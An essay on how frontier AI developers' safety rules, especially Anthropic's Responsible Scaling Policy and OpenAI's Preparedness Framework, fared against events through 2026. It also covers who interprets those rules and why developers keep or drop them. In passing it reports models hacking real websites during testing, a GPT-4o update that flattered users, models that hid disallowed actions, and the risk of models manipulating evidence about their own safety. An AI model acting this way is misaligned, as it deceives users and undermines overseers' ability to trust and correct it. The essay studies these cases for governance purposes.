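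OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had a cyber category when Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026, so the company had a description to test against and a duty to act. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to slow the release, and outsiders could compare that decision with a text the company had published more than a year earlier. But the category did not specify the full response, and OpenAI soon decided that it had to go beyond the framework.

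Models also did some hacking during testing, before any release. thezvi recounts an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review of past tests, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. The closest category in the RSP covers sabotage by misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. thezvi objects that Anthropic's analysis of this risk focuses on deliberate harm and neglects the damage a model may do incidentally while pursuing another goal. Release criteria would not have helped, because the damage came before anyone had to decide on a release.

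### Flattery: a problem OpenAI knew about but did not test for

A model can also cause trouble without any dangerous new ability. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. FXStreet (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

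The update had been through a review. OpenAI said its offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, "generally looked good" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It had also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get the new version with those of other users. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but admitted that this work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, according to OpenAI's account in ISPR's *Perils of presence*. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results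 because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. The Model Spec already contained principles of honesty and transparency, so the company had a standing rule on the subject, but nothing connected that rule to the decision to launch. OpenAI could have added a launch criterion for sycophancy as soon as it began to discuss the problem, without foreseeing any new capabilities.

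The testers' vague unease is harder to build into a rule. A rule could, for example, delay a launch for a week whenever several testers share a concern they can't yet explain. The delay would do little harm if the concern proved unfounded, and it would give the company time to find out what was bothering the testers.

The case also shows a weakness in using A/B tests to consult the public. Such a test resembles a vote, and in this one people preferred the flattering model. But someone may enjoy a flattering answer and still, on reflection, not want an assistant that praises bad decisions. OpenAI's later study of the Model Spec had a similar weakness, because participants judged single answers. Members of an assembly could discuss how a flattering assistant would affect its users over months, which neither method measured.

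### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Legislators also needed a way to identify dangerous models, and several chose the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

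Training computation is attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, and nobody has to settle whether a test of the model's biology skills is realistic. But it is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what legislators care about. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

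An example in Anthropic's policy gives an idea of how quickly such a threshold could age. It imagines a year in which developers use three times as much computation and also get three times as much from each unit of it. Suppose that efficiency kept improving at this rate. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 would take

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

operations three years later. That is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, as computation gets cheaper, more and more developers would cross the line with models that are unremarkable by the standards of the day. A fixed number would therefore miss some dangerous models while catching many that are not.

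Anthropic tried to correct for this in its own rules. They required full testing when a model's Effective Compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computation, had grown fourfold. They also required it once six months of improvements had accumulated in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a finished model. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

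A model's abilities and risks also depend on what happens after training, such as how long it may reason about a question and which tools and safeguards it has. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, yet Anthropic offered one to everybody and the other only to a small group. No training threshold could have separated them, because the computation behind them is essentially the same.

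Counting operations still makes sense as a first filter for deciding which developers must run expensive tests, but it works badly as the final judgement on a model. European law partly allows for this, since the European Commission can change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

### Six tripwires from December 2024

Karnofsky's *Sketch* is a good test of foresight because it tried to list the abilities, or "tripwires", that should trigger costly safeguards. Each had to involve a plausible threat that might emerge fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He presented the list as a starting point for debate and thought public input would be important, because deciding which catastrophes justify costly safeguards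 involves value judgements.

Two years later, the list of tripwires looks good. One was the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic now treats its leading models as having a similar ability, though partly as a precaution. Another was the ability to help a state with moderate resources build far more damaging weapons. That tripwire resembles the RSP's threshold for novel weapons, and developers still can't say with much confidence whether a model has reached it.

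Two of the tripwires concerned hacking. The first was a dramatic increase in the discovery of valuable software flaws. Karnofsky wrote that this might overwhelm defenders, but he thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker here than for some of the other risks. Mythos Preview probably reached this tripwire, or came close, in April 2026, and Anthropic withheld a model because of hacking. The second was a model that could bring a moderately resourced state's hacking up to the level of the best intelligence services. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, and from September it treated the model as Critical. This ability has therefore probably arrived too, although OpenAI's definition of Critical differs from the tripwire.

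Karnofsky later led the development of version 3.0 of the RSP, according to Williams and Freund. His own list of 2024 had two entries on hacking, and the policy had none. That makes a simple failure of imagination an unlikely explanation for the gap. (Karnofsky disclosed in 2024 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

The tripwire for AI research was a model that could do the work of a top company's research teams, or that dramatically sped up progress by any other means. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. But the evidence for such judgements has become thin. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would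 like". METR examined the company's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic has also revised the wording of the threshold several times.

The remaining tripwire, persuasion, is difficult to score. Karnofsky proposed comparing how much it costs to change one vote through conversations with an AI and through established methods such as television advertising. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 policy because it did not yet understand it well enough. Anthropic (2026) has since reported that the misuse of its models it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 included influence operations. This shows that people use AI for propaganda,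 but not that AI has made persuasion dramatically cheaper.

Models have reached, or probably have reached, three of the six tripwires. Two are in doubt, and the evidence on the last is inconclusive. Karnofsky drew up the list after talking to company teams, government institutes and specialists, which suggests that an assembly wouldn't need to forecast capabilities itself. It could take a list like this one and debate which entries deserve a firm rule. An assembly would not have learned about sycophancy from the list, because the damage from a flattering chatbot falls far short of $10 billion. Ordinary users might forecast problems like that better than security specialists.

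### Would people in 2020 have stopped by now?

Some critics argue that if AI companies had written if-then commitments in 2020, they might well have promised to pause when a model deceived people or only pretended to share its developer's aims. Models have since done such things or come close to it, the critics say, so companies should pause now, until safety researchers agree on the right protections and developers have put them in place. The critics think it hardly matters whether a model clearly met one of these hypothetical conditions, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

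The argument responds to a real problem, which is that people get used to each new ability and a company can redraw a threshold when a model reaches it. Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card that its models had, in rare cases, taken clearly disallowed actions and, in even rarer cases, seemed to hide this deliberately. Someone drafting a rule in 2020 might have thought this reason enough to stop.

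But because nobody wrote the commitments down, critics have to guess what they would have been, and people most easily remember the fears that came true. Past drafters also set some thresholds they later considered too strict. The first RSP required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, which roughly means copying themselves and surviving without human help. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. In October 2024 it turned this one into a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3 protections. Anthropic benefited from that conclusion, which is a reason to be suspicious of it but not evidence that the original threshold was right.

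Retroactive commitments also lack the main advantage that Kydland and Prescott saw in rules. A promise made in 2020 could have led companies to spend years preparing safeguards, but one that critics invent in 2026 comes too late to have that effect. If the pause has to last until researchers agree on the protections, a developer has no clear target and no idea when it will be allowed to continue.

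The idea is more useful as a check on shifting standards. An assembly could record today which abilities would alarm its members if they appeared within three years, and why. If one of those abilities appeared, the developer would have to explain in public why people should no longer be alarmed. This would make it harder for a company to lower its standards unnoticed, though it would not block a release by itself.

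### Three ways for a rule to fail

In some of these cases, the relevant rule did not name the danger. This happened with hacking in the RSP and sycophancy in OpenAI's release tests, and in both cases people at the company already knew about the problem. Public deliberation might have exposed these omissions, since someone could have asked why hacking was missing. To cover dangers that nobody has thought of, a rule needs a general clause. It could require a developer that finds a serious risk outside the listed categories to withhold the model, publish its reasons, and state what would have to change before release. Anthropic did the first two voluntarily with Mythos Preview.

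In biology and AI research, by contrast, the rules named the danger, but nobody could measure it reliably. More precise wording has helped little so far. It mattered more that in May 2025 Anthropic applied the protections before it knew whether they were required. A year later, it described its judgement on Mythos 5 as much less clear than earlier ones but still treated the model as below the threshold for novel weapons. An assembly that cares about this risk should therefore pay at least as much attention to who bears the burden of proof as to how the threshold is defined.

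A rule can also leave the safeguard undefined. The RSP of May 2025 set a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes, but it said only that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protections and would add details later. Anthropic had deliberately left these higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more about the models. It never defined them clearly, and version 3.0 dropped this approach. By then Anthropic thought that some of the protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

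Anthropic could have filled the gap with safeguards that were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. It deserves credit for being open about the problem, but an if-then commitment that doesn't specify the "then" commits a developer to very little. Citizens can't be expected to design defences against foreign intelligence services, but they could decide what happens while the safeguard is undefined. For example, they could decide that no model past the threshold may be released until independent experts have approved a safeguard.

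| Rule and date | What its authors foresaw | What came | How well it fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP threshold for basic weapons, May 2025 version | Models that help novices make known weapons | Models that pass the quick tests, with no proof of danger or safety | Right danger, but nobody could tell when a model had crossed; precaution filled the gap |
| RSP threshold for advanced weapons, 2025, redefined May 2026 | Models that greatly help expert teams | Many models that met an early 2026 wording if read literally; an unclear verdict on Mythos 5 | Poorly: loose wording and undefined safeguards |
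| RSP watch list, May 2025 | Discovery of zero-day exploits; tiered access as a response | Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026 | Very well, but Anthropic had deleted the entry six weeks earlier |
| OpenAI's cyber category, April 2025 version | Models that attack well-defended systems without human help | Astra, August 2026 | Well on the danger, less well on the response |
| OpenAI's release tests, April 2025 | Other faults in behaviour | A sycophantic update to GPT-4o | Missed, though OpenAI knew of the risk |
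| RSP threshold for autonomous replication, 2023 | Models that copy themselves and survive alone | A downgrade to a checkpoint in October 2024 | Too strict, in Anthropic's later view |
| Computation thresholds in law, 2023 to 2025 | Larger training runs producing more dangerous models | More efficient training, and risks that depend on tools and safeguards | Usable as a first filter, and getting worse with age |
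| Karnofsky's six tripwires, December 2024 | Weapons, hacking, persuasion and AI research | Three reached or probably reached, two in doubt, one unscored | Well as a list of dangers, less well as a guide to measuring them |

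## Who decides what a rule means when a decision is due?

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the outcome depends on who interprets the rule. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives and staff interpret it. Outside specialists sometimes comment, often after the decision, and the public has no role.

### The people who interpret

At Anthropic, a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, lists "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among the officer's duties. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, receives reports that the company has broken the policy, and can propose changes to its wording. Staff can take a complaint about the officer to a member of the board.

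Anthropic makes its broadest judgements in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its specialists draft a report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They must send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect board members, but only after they have approved it.

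The procedure changes if the case for going ahead depends on competitors. Suppose Anthropic concludes that the AI industry as a whole poses a high risk, but wants to proceed because its own models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major, so that judgement would probably fall first to the two executives whose power it limits. The Trust may not have the last word either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. (Mowshowitz is the writer of the newsletter thezvi.)

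Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, an early warning that a dangerous ability may be near. Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan.

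The people who interpret Anthropic's policy now have more to decide. The first RSP relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that a risk is contained; it does not list the safeguards they need. In Kaplow's terms, the policy has moved from rules towards standards. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately judge such arguments.

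### Twice as fast at what?

Anthropic has struggled to word its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 of the RSP described an ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic, this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers.

The two readings differ greatly. In the policy's example of a normal year, computation and efficiency both triple, for a combined 9-fold gain. A developer progressing at double that rate makes two years' gain in one year, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

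Suppose instead that AI only doubles researchers' productivity, while computation still triples. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments matter equally to finding better methods. In this model, the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of the researchers' speed. Doubling their speed therefore raises the yearly gain from better methods from 3 to 3^√2, or about 4.7, and the total gain from 9 to about 14. To reach 81 while computation only triples, methods would have to improve 27-fold, or 3³. That is three times the normal pace, so researchers would need to work 3² = 9 times as fast.

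| | Researchers' speed | Gain from better methods | Gain from computation | Total yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1× | 3× | 3× | 9× |
| Researchers twice as productive | 2× | 4.7× | 3× | 14× |
| Progress twice as fast | 9× | 27× | 3× | 81× |

The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a company whose researchers had become three times as productive would be over the threshold on one reading and far below it on the other. If an assembly had approved the sentence in version 3.0, some members could have voted for one rule and others for a very different one without noticing.

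Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, adopted the reading about the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it also described the revision as mostly a clarification, but added that the revision involved "some substantive changes" to match the threshold to what Anthropic had intended.

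By July, Anthropic also had to decide whether AI would cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might continue instead of speeding up.

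Version 3.4 therefore requires progress to be at least double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

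#### Progress that did not count

The question of cause had already mattered in April, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview. The model's gains over its predecessors were above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, according to the system card as quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

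The cause of faster progress matters because a company can speed up by buying more computers, even if its models haven't begun to accelerate their own development. But the causes are hard to separate, since a researcher may use AI to write the software that makes a larger computer cluster useful. Outsiders can compare models' scores on public tests, but they can't see what caused each gain. A rule based only on speed would be cruder but easier for them to check.

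The threshold was disputed again in the autumn. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

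The review came out on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, compared METR's published findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said in a system card that it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was somewhat uncertain. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

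As Zinner points out, both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. However, some duties in the RSP apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. If the company has met the threshold through its overall pace but no single model has, it is unclear whether any model is highly capable. The policy states that the threshold is meant to match that definition, which favours applying the duties. Someone at Anthropic still has to decide whether they apply, and one of them is to let outsiders review the company's Risk Reports.

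### What outside reviewers can see

Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader can't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that the public version omits too much. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review whenever it chooses, and it must approve the reviewer. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report.

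Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They receive an almost complete text of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust see the report, but does not yet require this.

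METR had already reviewed parts of the reports before the threshold was met. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that emerged after the model's release supported it. An internal reviewer might have found the same error, but probably would not have told the public that the company had reached a sound conclusion for inadequate reasons. The review came about three months after Anthropic had decided that the model was below the threshold.

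The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR saw much more for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed internal data provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

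But the public saw little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

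*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of exactly 2 falls in the middle of that range, so readers who can't see the stronger evidence have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR has no models to sell, but it is still far from a rule that citizens could apply themselves.

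### Do partner companies count as the public?

The other dispute about Mythos Preview was over a definition rather than a measurement. Version 3.0 of the RSP required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, but it did not define public deployment.

Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, then gave access to a small group of outside customers. When it announced Project Glasswing and published its risk analysis on 7 April, many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access.

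*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the analysis was probably late. In its system card, Anthropic cited the clause on released models to explain why it was publishing, even though ordinary people still could not use Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore seemed to accept that giving a model to selected organisations could count as public deployment. If so, the critic saw no principled reason to count access for the 40 organisations but not earlier access for some of the world's largest technology companies. The critic thought any deployment outside Anthropic should count as public.

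A reader who did not work at Anthropic defended the company, arguing that public deployment naturally means that members of the general public can use the model, which they could not. The reader suggested that the passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier card or from a plan for a general release. Others replied that, under this reading, the policy did not cover a model that was neither internal nor generally available. One commenter was tired of the defence that Anthropic had technically never promised something, and thought the company should stop making ambiguous commitments.

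The defender's narrow reading is closer to ordinary usage, but the critic's reading better serves the clause's purpose, which is to let people learn about a more capable model's risks when it leaves the company. Anthropic's own use of the clause also counts against the defender's reading. The company probably broke the rule as it seemed to understand it in April, though the wording is too loose to be sure.

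A second clause was even harder to apply. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published 42 days after internal use began, but the policy didn't say when it had to make the determination, so the company could have complied by making it about two weeks after it started using the model. It might also have decided that the clause did not apply. Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, and "significant" could refer to the size of the risk or the size of the increase.

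Later versions of the policy settled part of this. Under version 3.4, the clause on internal models applies if their risks "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, so "significantly" now clearly refers to the increase in risk. The clause is also limited to misalignment and automated research. But the policy still does not define public deployment or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model qualifies. The critic thought the episode mattered little for catastrophic risk in itself, but worried that a company unable to follow a simple checklist would do worse with harder judgements under the same time pressure.

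### When a model interprets the rule

The critic also asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether Anthropic had missed the 30-day deadline. The model found a strong case that Anthropic, its developer, had broken the policy. The critic thought the case was much less clear and rejected several of the model's arguments. People now regularly use models to interpret rules about AI, and the models' interpretations differ, as people's do.

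A model specification has to be interpreted in every conversation. No official can decide each time whether a persuasive letter a user requests would exploit somebody's weaknesses, so the model applies the understanding of the text it got from training. The developer therefore also interprets the specification when it chooses training examples, and users can't see that interpretation in the published text.

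In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Some of these differences reflect the developers' different aims, so the study also compared five OpenAI models that are all meant to follow the same Model Spec. Where the twelve models disagreed strongly, the OpenAI models were 5 to 13 times as likely to violate the Spec frequently.

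The study also used three models to judge whether answers complied with the Spec. They agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer could therefore change a compliance test's yes-or-no result by changing the judge. The same concern applies to OpenAI's collective alignment study, which relied on a single model's reading of the Spec.

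Courts have long dealt with this problem by using canons, general principles for reading laws, such as that a specific provision overrides a general one. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods modelled on legal practice, using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. One method revises ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement about them, much as a legislature or agency might. The other tells the model which interpretive principles to follow. Both made the judgements of a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent.

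Greater consistency is useful, but it doesn't ensure that models read a rule correctly. Models trained on similar text could all misread a rule in the same way, and a revision that makes them agree could remove a meaning the public wanted. Drafters could use disagreement between models as a warning. Before an assembly votes on a rule, they could have several models apply the draft, collect the cases where the models differ, and ask the members what they meant. This would take little effort, and it would probably have revealed the two readings of Anthropic's research threshold.

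Anthropic also uses models to check its own conduct. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Once the research threshold is met, the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for AI to search the company's records for problems, including training that departs from Claude's published constitution. A model can read far more than a human reviewer. But the same policy warns that models may become able to manipulate the evidence used to judge their safety, so a developer can't rely on them as the only reviewers.

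### Ways to limit the interpreter's freedom

The easiest remedy would be to publish the reasons for each interpretation. In the dispute over partners, Anthropic could have written a paragraph when the first outside company received Mythos Preview, explaining why this was not a public deployment. It would then have had to say in April what difference the other 40 organisations made. Publishing reasons would help less with the research threshold, because much of the evidence is secret. But Anthropic could still have published an estimate, with a margin of error, of how much of Mythos Preview's above-trend gain came from AI, so that people could see how near the model was to the threshold.

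Developers could also treat earlier interpretations as precedents by keeping a public list, following it in later cases, and explaining any departure. A ruling on partner access would have been useful again within months, because Anthropic also released Mythos 5 to a small group. Precedents on the research threshold would have been useful only briefly. Anthropic changed the wording in April and again in July, and a ruling on the old text may be little help in interpreting the new one. Anthropic has tended to settle ambiguities by rewriting the policy. In 2024, for example, it acknowledged replacing some of its tests although the RSP could be read as requiring a policy update first, and it resolved the ambiguity in the next version.

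Outside reviewers would have more influence if they could decide what a rule means before the company acts. The result might often be the same. METR's researchers mostly leaned towards thinking the July models were below the research threshold, so a binding ruling might well have agreed with Anthropic. But the public would have learned much sooner that the question was close. The partner dispute would suit the third-party review of procedures that the RSP already requires about once a year. A reviewer needs no knowledge of machine learning to decide what "publicly" means, but an annual review may come long after the release.

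A duty to treat doubt as a reason for caution would have changed the most. The RSP of May 2025 had such a duty for its weapons thresholds. If Anthropic had applied it to automated research, METR's finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold would have been enough for the company to treat the threshold as crossed, almost four months before it announced the crossing. Anthropic's planned response is mainly security research, better records, tests of alignment and safeguards, and published reports, so starting early would have been a fairly small burden.

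The same duty would be a much greater burden if crossing the threshold meant halting development. Almost any model might be dangerous in some way, so a company could never release anything if any doubt were enough to require a halt. A rule therefore has to specify how much doubt is enough. For example, it could require the safeguards if independent reviewers think there is at least a one-in-four chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and require a halt only at a higher probability. Reviewers would still disagree about the probability, but the company could no longer choose the standard of proof after seeing the results.

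Caution could also have done harm in the partner dispute. It would have meant publishing the risk analysis before the first outside company used Mythos Preview, which might have alerted attackers to the model's hacking abilities weeks before the partners could start repairing their software. Anthropic could instead have given the analysis confidentially to the Trust or a government agency at once and published it in April. The rule would have to explicitly allow this, or the company would again be deciding for itself when secrecy was justified.

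Citizens can't determine whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2, especially from redacted evidence. But they could choose the standard of proof in advance and answer some questions of meaning when a decision is due. If an assembly's organisers kept a dozen members on call, those members could decide in an afternoon whether a release to Apple and Microsoft was the kind they had wanted to hear about.

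## What makes a developer keep a rule it has set itself?

A developer that dislikes what its rule requires can interpret the rule generously or change it. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026, removing the policy's best-known promise.

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0 contains no such promise. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 protections it already had, whatever its competitors do. The stronger protections it once planned for more dangerous models are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers don't.

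### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause may not make anyone safer. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

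A pause by Anthropic makes the world safer only if the yearly risk from its own models is greater than the risk the pause would add from everyone else's. Suppose Anthropic's models add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and all other models add 10 in 10,000. A pause would raise the total from 11 to 12 if the others' share grew to 12, but lower it to 10.5 if their share grew only to 10.5. A pause might even reduce the others' share, if it persuaded governments or competitors to slow down. Anthropic did not estimate either risk when it explained the rewrite, so its argument could be right but is unproven.

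Ambiguous test results had also made the thresholds less useful for persuading others to act. Anthropic doubted that it could build some of the later safeguards alone, and it saw American policy turning towards competitiveness and economic growth. It wanted to restructure its own policy before its models reached the higher thresholds.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself in public. One goal is to search for security flaws better than the hundreds of outsiders who take part in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic does not regard the goals as hard commitments and may change them, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it.

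### Promises as deadlines for staff

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is defending his own work and his employer's, but his account of how the old rule worked inside the company is unusually detailed.

Karnofsky mainly wanted these policies to serve as a forcing function, a public target that a company works hard to meet because missing it would be embarrassing. He says a large voluntary pause was never a core aim. The clearest success was Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The classifiers that block such help had to run in every relevant product, including on other companies' platforms. Engineers had to keep them fast and cheap, and other staff had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions. These jobs belonged to teams with different managers and priorities. Karnofsky thinks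 the work would have stalled without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether it deserved so much effort.

The RSP led Anthropic to put more effort into protecting its models' weights, but Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from duller security measures that would have stopped a wider range of attacks.

At the next level, the requirement stopped working as a forcing function. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company's models would cross thresholds that called for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon.

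The rule also affected the people who judged the models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down by itself, which would have hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, done little for the public. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than a world record.

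Later events partly support him. In November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. An earlier form of that threshold was one of two that Karnofsky thought would force a pause or slowdown under the old policy. With no pause at stake, Anthropic made the announcement even though it did not think its newest model had met the threshold by itself. It might have found reasons to wait if the announcement had stopped its research. But the timing also supports the critics, because Anthropic gave up its promise shortly before it would probably have had to keep it.

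Anthropic could instead have relieved the pressure by keeping the consequence and letting someone outside the company judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's account is good evidence that a company is a poor judge of a threshold that could stop its own business, but not that nobody else could apply one. He regards outside review as still experimental, because few organisations have both the expertise and enough independence from Anthropic and its staff.

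### What people had relied on

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the pause as binding. Some complained that the company had made the promise look firmer than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this, but points out that the company could always revise the policy.

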